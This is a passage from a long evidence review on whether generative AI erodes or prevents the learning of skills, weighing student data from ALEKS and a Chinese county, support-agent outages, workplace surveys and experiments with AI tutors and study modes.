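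In simplified form, the researchers' model says:

log(time) = topic + quarter + β × W × T

Here W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and T is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The topic term accounts for some topics taking longer than others, and the quarter term accounts for anything that affects all problems at once. For college students, β was −0.0284, a fall of 2.8% per quarter, which compounds to 26.9% over eleven quarters.

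| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. If that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the true falls are larger, about 36% in college and 37% in high school.

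A fall of 27% could mean that every attempt took 27% less time, or that one attempt in five took a fifth of the usual time and the rest took as long as before. Both would give about the same result because the model averages the logarithm of time. We can't tell which happened because the records don't include who used AI.

Rismanchian and colleagues checked whether students had simply become quicker at word problems by looking at a placement test that more than 400 US colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. Some students take it at a supervised test centre and others at home. Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students' relative speed didn't change, give or take 3%. This is good evidence that AI explains the faster answers on the unsupervised test, and it makes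 AI the most likely reason for the drop in study time too.

### Did the ALEKS students learn less?

Students can spend less time on a problem without learning less from it, so the researchers measured learning with a small set of questions from the same placement test. Students usually take the test once at home, practise on the platform and then take it again. The researchers looked at the second attempt and kept only questions that the software had assigned at random, about one in thirty, because it normally chooses questions to match a student's level.

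In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 70% right, they would now get about 64% right. But this result is based on 6,698 answers, compared with millions of records for study time. Those answers cover 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five per question per quarter. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.56 to 0.98, so the same students' new score could be anywhere from 57% to just under 70%.

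The result also depends on how the researchers analysed it. When they modelled the change as a single step after ChatGPT's release instead of a steady decline, the fall in the odds was 18% and no longer statistically significant. They also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random to see how often chance would produce an effect this large. It did so 5.6% of the time when they shuffled all the questions and 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

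On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could plausibly have caused performance to fall on supervised tests but rise on unsupervised ones. However, students using AI during the unsupervised tests would be enough to explain the rise, and something else could have caused the fall.

The pandemic is one possible cause. A student who entered college in 2024 was in about eighth grade when schools closed in 2020, while one who entered in 2022 was already in high school. If missing teaching at the younger age hurt students more on word problems than on graph problems, scores would have fallen in the same way without AI. The result held when the researchers left out tests taken during the worst of the pandemic, but the remaining data still included later students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted.

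The study-time records and the test answers also come from different students, so nobody can check whether those who rushed their practice later got questions wrong. If AI did cause the fall, it is a case of never-skilling, because the study compares successive groups of students and doesn't follow anyone who lost a skill.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The findings aren't especially flattering to the company, since ALEKS assesses students' knowledge from answers that a chatbot may have written. But McGraw Hill also has some reason to welcome evidence against free chatbots, because it sells maths software. The data are available to outsiders only on request.

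This method will also become harder to use. AI agents can increasingly read a screen and operate a browser, so they will eventually be able to solve graph problems too.

### Exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines up to 30 months of homework and exam data for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. It identifies AI users from their own reports. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% said they had already used it.

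Because students started at different times, the researchers could compare those who had begun with those who never did. For students who started in month g, the estimated effect in a later month t is:

Effect(g, t) = (their change from month g−1 to t) − (never-users' change over the same months)

For example, if users' scores fell from 100 to 82 while never-users' scores rose from 100 to 102, the effect would be −20. The researchers then averaged these effects over all starting months. This method works only if the two groups' scores would have changed similarly without AI. The groups had similar backgrounds, and their scores were almost identical until the month when the users said they began using AI.

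After that their results diverged sharply. The table shows the effects 6 to 10 months after starting.

| Outcome | AI available? | Effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | Yes | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | Yes | −19 minutes, from about 64 |
| Monthly closed-book exams | No | −20% |

Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam. Those exams decide which school or university a student can attend, so low effort is an unlikely explanation.

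The losses were larger in social sciences (27%) than in science and maths (22%), English (17%) or Chinese (9%). They were also larger among students who had started with high marks. Students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%.

The timing of the harm suggests never-skilling more than forgetting. The harm to scores on the monthly exams, which mostly cover recent lessons, was complete within six months. The entrance exams cover several years of work, and the harm to those scores took about two years to reach its full size. If students had been forgetting what they already knew, their scores on older material should have dropped sooner. Never-skilling would produce a slower decline, because each month of copied homework would add to the material they had never learned.

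### Are the Chinese effects too large?

Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's human capital work, calls this "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. By comparison, a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations.

The SD figure is large partly because each student's score is an average over seven to nine subjects, and such averages vary less than scores in one subject. In maths alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD.

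Strömberg and colleagues say their effects are close to the 17% exam loss in the Turkish trial. The percentages are similar, but measured in standard deviations the Turkish loss was 0.19, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in maths. Months of copied homework should do more harm than a few practice sessions with AI, but a difference that large still needs explaining.

Demombynes suggests that some other change in students' lives may have led them both to start using AI and to do worse at school, such as parents moving away for work, as many do in parts of China. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI ever had a six-month fall as large as the average fall among users. Such changes are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole effect, and Demombynes agrees that their role was probably minor.

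The starting dates are a more serious problem because students reported them from memory, up to nearly three years later. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered their accounts, but nobody knows how many did. A student whose marks had slipped might also date her AI use from then, which would make AI use and falling marks look more closely linked than they were. The homework records reduce this concern somewhat, since the school system's timestamps show students finishing homework much faster after the reported dates.

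However, the earliest results are hard to believe. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that in early 2023, students who had used AI for five months were already scoring about 25% lower, the largest loss of the period. The first of these students said they had started in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT was available. The tools available then were much weaker, and it's difficult to see how they could have done a teenager's homework well enough to cause so much harm. If the students gave dates that were too early, the harm must have appeared even faster. The estimated loss later shrank to about 16%, which the researchers attribute to students or teachers adapting.

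The long-term results also depend on early users, because anyone with two years' use by June 2025 had started by mid-2023, when few students in the county used AI. Averaged over all users, the loss on each entrance exam was about 7%. That average includes many recent starters, but it covers a much more typical group of students.

Overall, the study is good evidence that heavy use of AI for homework harmed learning in this county. Its estimates of the size of the harm need confirmation from another county, preferably with starting dates taken from the AI companies' records.

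### Students who finished fastest

Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% spent less than 50 minutes on an assignment, and almost no non-users finished that quickly. These students scored high on homework and very low on exams, and Strömberg and colleagues conclude that they mostly had AI do the work. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time.

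This has led to a dispute about whether AI is to blame. The essay *the 50 percent problem* quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, who argued that AI users do as well as non-users or better once you control for study time. The essay replies that this control removes the main finding. If AI harms students by leading them to study less, comparing only students who studied for the same amount of time will hide the harm.

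As with the Middlebury and Brazilian trials, learning per hour can differ from total learning, and Richards's comparison measures only learning per hour. Total learning matters more for a parent or a school, unless they can make students keep working.

The Chinese evidence is weak even for learning per hour. The students who kept working chose to, or had parents who made them. Their marks before AI were average, so they weren't simply the best students, but they may have been more careful in ways those marks don't show. The sample is also very small at the longest homework times. Strömberg told the essay's author that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on homework, each in a single month.

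Spending less time on homework doesn't explain the whole loss either. The researchers estimate that AI users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5% to 6% of their total study time including lessons. For that to lower exam scores by 20%, an hour of homework must be far more valuable than an average hour of study, or students must have had AI do other work as well. Both are plausible, since practising from memory is unusually good for learning and students who copy their weekend homework probably copy smaller tasks too, though the study didn't measure those tasks.

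### Software outages as a withdrawal test

The main contrary evidence comes from office workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for an American software company. From late 2020, some of them had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, that suggested replies during live chats. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. They resolved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant.

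The assistant occasionally stopped working. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could take. These outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and customers kept asking questions throughout.

An outage of the AI assistant works as an unplanned withdrawal test. The agents couldn't prepare for it, and they kept doing their normal job with real customers. The researchers compared the length of each agent's chats during outages with their length before she had AI, and used agents without the assistant to account for other changes over time. If using AI had eroded her skill, her chats should have taken longer during outages than they did before she had it.

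Instead they were 15% to 25% shorter. The improvement was small when the outage came one month after an agent got the assistant and larger when it came after three. This suggests that agents were learning from the assistant's suggestions. The NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* cites the outage results as a sign that the system did not deskill workers.

That conclusion is reasonable for speed, but the researchers had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem. A shorter chat could mean the agent knew the answer or gave up looking for it.

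The improvement during the outages is also oddly large, since chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before when the assistant was working. Agents had no obvious reason to be faster without it, so chance or easier questions during the outages may have inflated the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are noisy and that the mix of chats may have differed.

The gains during outages came from agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who had often ignored them were no faster than before they had AI. Agents may learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts, though those who were keen to learn may also have been more willing to try.

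There is less evidence about the best agents, who had the most skill to lose. The outage analysis separates agents by how closely they followed the assistant, but not by how good they were. With AI, the best agents' chats became slightly less successful, yet they relied on its suggestions more over time. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised trial with customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, similarly found that customer ratings rose for the weakest agents and fell for the strongest. It leaves long-term learning and deskilling to later research.

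### Why the students and workers differ

| | ALEKS students | Chinese students | Support agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose to use AI | Students, but the records don't show which ones | Students, who later said when they began | Managers gave access, and agents chose which suggestions to use |
| Compared with | Graph problems | Students who never used AI | Agents without the assistant |
| Measured without AI | Supervised test answers | Closed-book exams | Length of chats during outages |
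| Time since AI arrived | About three years | Up to 30 months | Several months |
| Result | Odds of a correct answer down 25% | Monthly exam scores down 20% | Chats 15% to 25% shorter |

The biggest weakness of the Chinese study is that students chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been about to change in other ways. The ALEKS study avoids this problem by comparing problems instead of people, but it can't identify who used AI. Selection was less of a problem among the support agents, because their access depended largely on when a training session had space. Managers did tend to pick better agents. Before AI, the agents who later got it resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did, but the researchers compared changes in each agent's own work.

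The studies of students measured knowledge much more directly and over a longer time. An agent could forget how to solve a difficult problem and still get through an ordinary chat quickly. Several months may also be too short for such a loss to become noticeable, especially in people who still do the job every day.

But the agents also used AI differently from students, who can hand in homework written by a chatbot without reading it and, in China, would get better marks for doing so. A support agent has to decide whether a suggestion makes sense while the customer is waiting, and soon finds out if it was wrong. On average the agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they received, so they were still doing most of the work themselves.

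## What users say about their own skills

Surveys can cover professions that no trial has studied, and many of the alarming percentages in news stories about deskilling come from them. But the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and people often don't know how well they would work without AI.

### Worries about deskilling

Lenharo reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses are worried about losing their skills. These figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the US in March 2026. Ipsos asked, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", so respondents could have been thinking of themselves, their trainees or the whole profession. It also surveyed 254 patients, who have no clinical skills of their own to lose, and 68% of them were concerned. Wolters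 Kluwer sells clinical information tools, so it may benefit if clinicians distrust general chatbots.

In a larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 1,163 physicians rated their concern about skill loss in each of three groups of people on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Whose skills? | Physicians answering 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
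| Their colleagues | 40% |
| Their own | 28% |

The association also reports in its summary that 88% are concerned about skill loss, but that figure includes people who are only mildly concerned. The 28% is a better measure of how many doctors seriously fear for their own skills.

Doctors may be right to worry most about trainees, who risk never developing skills in the first place ("never-skilling"). Early-career physicians were also more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with over 30 years in practice (21%). Doctors' greater worry about colleagues than about themselves could reflect overconfidence, but a doctor has many colleagues and may be thinking of the few who rely on AI most.

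Employees in other jobs have similar worries. In a survey for the software company GoTo, reported by Fair Play Talks, 39% of employees said that depending too much on AI was weakening their skills and making them "less intelligent". This combines two claims, so employees who agreed with only one had no good way to answer.

Executives' views of their staff are even weaker evidence. In a survey by the consultancy Horváth, described in osna.fm's *Will AI Skills Erosion Force Businesses to Retrain Workforces?*, 74% of respondents agreed that AI makes employees unlearn independent thinking and trust its answers uncritically. That statement combines two claims, and an executive who agreed may have seen only the uncritical trust. Business leaders quoted in BCG's *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Critical Skills* (2026) think analysis and creative thinking are at risk, while empathy and leadership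 are safer. Some had noticed teams accepting AI-generated analyses without questioning the logic. BCG is a consultancy that advises companies on such problems.

### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

The most careful of the surveys, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), is about what people do while they use AI. The survey asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly for real examples of tasks they had done with it. For each of the 936 usable examples, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the result.

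Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. The table shows how the odds of their reporting it changed with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, with the other ratings held constant.

| Confidence in | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | × 0.50 |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | × 1.30 |
| One's own ability to evaluate the result | × 1.36 |

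If a worker had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, one more point of confidence in the AI for that task would be associated with a chance of about 43%, and two more points with about 27%. The study found no detectable link between critical thinking and general trust in AI, although people often describe it as showing that trust in AI goes with less critical thinking.

The difficulty of the task could explain much of this pattern. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional, knew it could do so easily, and saw no need for critical thinking, which may have been sensible. If people mostly trust AI with easy tasks, and easy tasks need less thought, people will think less when they trust AI more, even if confidence itself has no effect. Lee and colleagues did not measure difficulty, and they say their analysis does not establish causation.

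Most participants also said that thinking took less effort with AI. They reported less effort in 79% of the relevant examples for understanding and organising information, and in 55% for evaluating it. But less effort can mean that AI made the same thinking easier, that it did the thinking for them, or that nobody did it. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused an easier task with less critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer.

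Other researchers have overstated these results. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes the survey as linking frequent AI use to lower mental effort, but everyone surveyed was a regular user, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare heavier users with lighter ones. They also didn't test anyone's thinking, with or without AI, so the survey can't show that skills had declined.

### AI use and critical-thinking scores

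Gerlich (2025) did compare heavier and lighter users in *AI Tools in Society*, the survey of 666 people that Riva and colleagues cite. Frequent users of AI had lower critical-thinking scores. Gerlich recruited participants in the UK, partly through social media, and nearly half had a doctorate.

The critical thinking scores come from eight questions in the published questionnaire that ask people to rate their own habits and confidence, such as how often they compare sources or how well they can spot fake news. Gerlich refers to the Halpern assessment, an established test in which people work through realistic problems, but the questionnaire contains no problems to solve.

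Four of the eight questions also mention AI. One is about how often people question the motives behind information from AI tools. Someone who distrusts AI will probably use it less and question it more, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same attitude twice.

The size of the correlation is also uncertain. It is −0.49 in one of the paper's tables and −0.68 in another, even after the September 2025 correction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 24% for the first figure and 46% for the second. Gerlich's best-fitting statistical model explained 37% of the variation in scores among the people whose data were used to build it, but only about 12% when tested on other people.

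### Which way the correlation runs

Even a precisely measured correlation between AI use and scores on a good test of critical thinking would not show that AI had weakened anyone's thinking. Suppose 100 people dislike checking sources and 100 enjoy it. AI appeals more to the first group, so 80 of them become heavy users, compared with 40 of the second. A survey would then show that 67% of heavy users dislike checking sources (80 of 120), compared with 25% of light users (20 of 80), even though using AI had changed nobody's thinking.

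Some of Lee and colleagues' participants accepted AI's answers by default because they doubted their ability to check grammar or write a legal letter. Low confidence could lead people to use AI more, and if that reduces practice, their skills could weaken.

Age and education may also affect both measures. In Gerlich's sample, younger people used AI more and scored lower, while more educated people used it less and scored higher. Education alone doesn't explain much of the pattern, since adjusting for it using the correlations in the first table only changes the correlation from −0.49 to about −0.42. Differences in personality or type of work would be harder to rule out because the questionnaire barely covers them.

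Gerlich argues that AI use weakens thinking through cognitive offloading. The analysis splits the total association between AI use and critical thinking into two parts:

−0.42 = −0.25 (through offloading) − 0.17 (everything else)

Gerlich measured AI use, offloading and thinking at the same time, so the results can't show that AI use led to offloading, which then weakened thinking. People who dislike analysis may both search online more and use AI more, which could produce the same results. The offloading questions cover activities like using Google and storing reminders on a phone, so they may partly measure a general liking for technology.

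The bias can also hide harm. If the most capable employees adopt AI first, heavy users may still score above average after losing some skill. Following the same people over time would help, especially if researchers tested them before they started using AI.

### Why people misjudge their own skills

Learners who mistake smooth practice for learning are one example of how ease can mislead people. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) reviews research on "processing fluency", the feeling that a mental task is going smoothly. This feeling can make people more confident that information is accurate, and people who feel more confident tend to spend less time thinking further. Searching online can also make people overestimate their own knowledge. A fluent explanation from a chatbot could easily make users both more confident that the answer is accurate and more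 likely to overestimate what they know.

Never-skilling is particularly hard to notice. Someone who practises with AI may accurately report that she has improved, but she cannot know how much more she would have learned without it. Atrophy should be easier to notice, because people who lose a skill can remember what they used to be able to do.

People can also think they have lost a skill when they haven't. One of Gerlich's interviewees said of relying on AI, "It's like I'm losing my ability to think critically." The interviewee may be right, or working without AI may only feel harder compared with using it.

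When researchers have compared self-reports with measurements, the two have often disagreed. Turkish students who used a plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and former AI users in the Othello experiment thought they had done better than the control group when their results were about the same. Experienced doctors may instead worry too much about losing skill, since the Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies found no clear loss.

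People may also hide how much they rely on AI. In a survey for the software company WalkMe, 32.5% of US workers admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026). Workers may have become more honest with their employers, or less willing to admit it in a survey when they are not.

### What engineers have stopped practising

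People can describe what they do more reliably than they can judge how skilled they are. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). The staff estimated that they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier.

If work involving Claude gave no practice, an expert's skill in the skill-stock model would fall from 100 to about 87 over a year, at the assumed decay rate of 2% a month. If that work gave half as much practice as unaided work, her skill would fall to about 94. The survey can't show which figure is more accurate, but it gives researchers a rough idea of how much practice could be lost.

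Some engineers said in interviews that they no longer read the documentation and surrounding code they once went through to find a fault. That reading had taught them how the whole system worked, even when it didn't help with the fault. More than half of the staff used Claude for debugging every day, and debugging was where programmers with AI fell furthest behind in the Trio trial. A longer trial could therefore test whether engineers can diagnose a fault in a system they have worked on for months with AI.

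Others said AI had sped up their learning or let them work in unfamiliar areas. This doesn't contradict the Trio result, because that trial gave everyone the same two tasks.

Nobody knows how common any of these experiences were. Anthropic quotes engineers who worried about losing skills and others who didn't, but does not count them. None of the 24 questions in its *Claude at Work Survey* is about skill loss. Respondents also had to give their names, and staff of an AI company may be reluctant to criticise its product when they can be identified. They are also unusually keen users, and the models they had then were much weaker than today's.

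### Skills people are content to lose

Tests can measure whether a skill has declined, but finding out whether people mind requires asking them. One engineer told Anthropic, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," but added that those skills could come back if needed. Another reported losing only less important skills, such as making charts. Anthropic staff said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their AI-assisted work themselves, so they are probably happy to avoid some of the practice they have lost.

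People usually relearn lost skills quickly, but that helps only those who once had them. One senior engineer said that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep learning.

People can also be wrong about which skills they can do without. Several engineers said they need coding skills to supervise Claude, even if they no longer write much code. Some do tasks without it to maintain their skills. A trial could test whether this practice helps them supervise AI by randomly assigning some engineers to keep doing part of their coding without AI, then giving everyone AI-written code with serious design flaws to review.

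### Where surveys should send researchers next

Surveys can also identify important uses of AI that trials have not covered. Among the doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association, 39% used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, and 30% used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Yet studies of doctors' unaided skills have mostly tested how well they find growths during colonoscopies. Researchers could also test whether doctors who rely on AI summaries can still find the weaknesses in a medical study, or whether those who rely on AI to draft notes miss more when they write their own.

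The office workers in Lee and colleagues' study said they put less effort into gathering information and more into checking it, and less into producing work and more into directing the AI. If skills depend on practice, these workers may stay good at checking while getting worse at research and drafting without AI. A trial that tested only checking, as the final task for patent lawyers did, would not detect that decline.

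## Assistants designed to keep users practising

Most studies let people choose whether to ask AI for answers or for explanations. Some experiments instead give everyone the same AI tool and steer randomly chosen participants towards using it to learn. Contractor and Reyes compare six of these experiments in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The table shows how much each kind of steering changed scores on later tests taken without AI.

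| What the researchers added | Who was learning | Compared with the same or a plain AI, unsteered | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor that withheld answers | Turkish high-school students, maths | +0.18 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Five set prompts | US undergraduates, construction | +0.78 SD | +0.86 SD |
| Guidance by email | Chilean undergraduates, econometrics | +0.22 SD | Everyone had AI |
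| Compulsory note-taking | Secondary-school pupils, reading | +0.13 to +0.14 SD | No ordinary control group |
| A tutor that gave only hints | Munich undergraduates, programming | −0.06 SD | −0.07 SD |
| Written guidance | Nottingham students, Esperanto | −0.16 SD | −0.12 SD |

For Munich and Nottingham, the third column shows the difference between two reported effects, and both differences could easily be due to chance. A design can also work better than the plain tool but leave people no better off than if they had never had AI, as the Turkish tutor did.

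### Set prompts and compulsory notes

The largest effect comes from a small experiment in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Undergraduates were taught some basic construction concepts from slides, then reviewed the material with the slides, with a chatbot that drew on the course materials, or with the same chatbot and five set prompts. For each topic, the prompts asked the chatbot to explain the concept in two or three sentences, list its key points, give a real-world example, name a concept that students often confuse with it, and correct the most important misconception.

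On a test immediately afterwards, the students with set prompts averaged 18.9 points out of 27, compared with 15.7 for those who used the chatbot freely and 15.4 for those with slides. Hou and colleagues conclude that the prompts helped with explanation and reasoning but not with recall, because only the open-ended questions showed a significant difference across the three groups. But the benefit may not have been specific to reasoning, since the prompts raised scores by about 0.6 SD on both the open-ended and the multiple-choice questions compared with free use of the chatbot.

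These prompts leave most of the work to the AI, which picks the key points, supplies the example and identifies the misconception. But the learning theory behind the prompts holds that students should organise and connect the ideas themselves. The students may have learned more because they asked better questions and got better explanations, which is useful but isn't the same as practising more.

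The groups had about 30 students each, so the true advantage of set prompts over free use could be from about 0.3 to 1.3 standard deviations. Hou and colleagues excluded students with incomplete answers, who made up 22% of the group with set prompts and 11% of the group without them. If the less patient students gave up on the prompts, the ones who remained would have scored higher even if the prompts did not help. Students rated the two ways of using the chatbot as about equally efficient (0.94 and 1.06 on a scale from −3 to 3), so the prompts did not seem to save them any effort.

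Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) required some pupils to take notes while using AI to understand a text, and this slightly raised their later scores. Pupils decided how long to spend, so the notes may have helped partly by keeping them at the text for longer. A teacher may be happy with that, but it means the gain took extra time.

### Advice on how to use AI

Telling students how to learn with AI takes little effort. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested such guidance in an econometrics course in Chile, where all the students could use a chatbot built from ten semesters of course materials. Before the midterm exam, a third of them received three emails encouraging them to try it. Before the final exam, a new random half received three emails about how to use it. The advice was to have the chatbot take them through problems step by step, set practice questions and give feedback,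 and to check what it said.

| | Encouragement to use the chatbot | Guidance on how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used it | 51% → 62% | 49% → 60% |
| Effect on the next exam | +0.05 SD | +0.22 SD |
| 95% interval | −0.17 to +0.28 SD | +0.02 to +0.41 SD |

The guidance raised the pass rate on the final from 65% to about 77%. Among the business students, whose exam had two parts, scores rose by 5 points on the open questions and hardly at all on the multiple-choice ones.

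Gallegos concludes that students gain more from guidance than from simply adopting the tool. That is plausible, but the intervals for the two effects overlap a great deal, and the difference (about 0.17 SD) could be due to chance. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, so they may have taken any email about it more seriously. However, 35% of the students who weren't meant to get the guidance said they had seen it, often through friends, which probably made the guidance look less effective.

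Franco and colleagues gave students in Nottingham a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice questions. Some had ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn, and some could only browse the web. The advice made students less likely to paste the practice questions into ChatGPT, but it didn't raise their exam scores.

Students with AI also attempted fewer practice questions. Chatting with the AI instead of pasting gives a student no more practice if the chat takes up the same 20 minutes. The Chilean students had days to prepare, and the emails gave them prompts for generating extra questions, so they could practise more as well as avoid a shortcut. This may explain the different results, though the experiments also differed in subject, stakes and length.

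### A tutor that gives only hints

In the Munich experiment, the hint-only tutor Iris and ordinary ChatGPT both raised scores on the exercise, but neither improved learning. Bassner and colleagues analysed only 275 of the 452 students, roughly 90 per group, so they could have missed a benefit or harm of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

A tutor that withholds answers can prevent a loss of learning only if the plain chatbot causes one. In Turkey the chatbot did, and the tutor removed nearly all of the loss. In Munich, students with ChatGPT learned about as much as students without AI (a difference of −0.01 SD), so Iris had little loss to prevent. For its users to outperform both groups, Iris would have had to teach better than ordinary web resources, which is much harder than withholding answers.

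*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) reports that only Iris raised students' intrinsic motivation (their interest in the work for its own sake). Over a whole course, that could lead them to practise more. The paper also warns that unrestricted ChatGPT gives students a feeling of smooth progress that hides weaker learning, but the test scores in this experiment don't show weaker learning.

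More elaborate instructions don't reliably make an AI a better tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much people improved on material for the GRE, a US test for graduate admissions, after lessons from AI. In a pilot with three AI tutors, people gained more when the tutors had short instructions. With two later models, people gained more when the instructions were longer (18.8 points versus 15.3 for Claude Opus 5, and 19.2 versus 14.7 for Gemini 3.6 Flash). The later groups studied at different times and weren't randomly assigned, so the learners may have differed. Still, a company probably can't write one good set of tutoring instructions and reuse it for every new model.

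### Study modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each added a setting that users can turn on to make the company's chatbot act more like a tutor. OpenAI's study mode for ChatGPT asks users what they already know, breaks a topic into steps, and gives hints and quiz questions before answers. Anthropic's learning mode for Claude does much the same. A version for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, leaves some marked pieces of code for the user to write. Google's Guided Learning for Gemini adds diagrams, videos and quizzes.

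The user can leave any of these modes with one click and ask for the full solution. The Turkish students couldn't do this, because their tutor had instructions to refuse and they had no other chatbot during the lesson. A student doing homework can also switch to another chatbot, so a study mode works only for as long as she chooses to use it. Students who mainly want to finish, and so have the most to gain from such a mode, are probably the least likely to turn it on.

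Only one of the 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled, the Sierra Leone trial, tested a mode of this kind. In it, Google's own LearnLM team found a gain from Guided Learning. The team compared it with ordinary lessons, not with ordinary Gemini, so the trial can't show whether the tutoring behaviour made the difference. Teachers also built the tool into their lessons. The result is encouraging for schools that want to do the same, but it is little evidence about students who have to choose the mode themselves.

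Khanmigo, a well-funded AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, asks questions instead of giving answers, but experience with it is a reason for caution. In June 2024 the charity's founder, Sal Khan, called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen. By April 2026 he was telling the news site Chalkbeat that for many students it had been a non-event, according to *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (2026). This could mean that students rarely used it or that it made little difference when they did.

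Students may need to keep using study modes, because the evidence suggests that the good habits they learn there don't carry over to ordinary chatbots. In a graduate robotics course described in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025), some students used ChatGPT through a form that made them structure their requests. They put more of their own thinking into their prompts while using the form, but went back to prompting like the other students once they could use ChatGPT freely.

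The effects of direct teaching may last a little longer. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) gave programming students brief instruction in writing prompts that help them learn. Among other things, it scored whether students told the AI what role to play, such as a tutor. In the group that improved most, this score rose by 60 percentage points right after the instruction, but at a later test it was only 23 points above its starting level. These scores measure how students wrote prompts, not what they learned.

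### Answering first, waiting and rationing

Another approach is to leave the assistant as it is and control when people can use it. The simplest version makes them attempt an answer first. People remember more if they try to answer a question before looking it up, according to research on web searches reviewed in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026). Attempts help even when they are wrong, probably because they show people what they don't know. The experiment with AI maths explanations found the same pattern.

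Making people wait for AI help does not necessarily make them try the work themselves. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 students in Berlin study an economics textbook for 25 minutes before a test. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some only after the first 10 minutes. The researchers expected the delay to help because students would have to read the text first.

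| Access to the tutor | Effect on the test, compared with the textbook alone |
|---|---|
| All 25 minutes | +0.34 SD |
| Last 15 minutes only | +0.13 SD (not significant) |

The delay seems to have reduced students' learning by about 0.21 SD, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). Students who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor appeared, while the others used it a little at first and then gradually more. Fischer and colleagues think the bursts interrupted students' learning.

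Students who waited may have gained less because they had the tutor for only 60% of the time. If its benefit grows in proportion to the time available, they should have gained about 0.20 SD, which is well within the margin of error of the 0.13 SD they did gain. They also had no problems to hand in and couldn't finish early, so the delay could not help by preventing them from copying or cutting their study short. For homework, where both are possible, a delay might still help.

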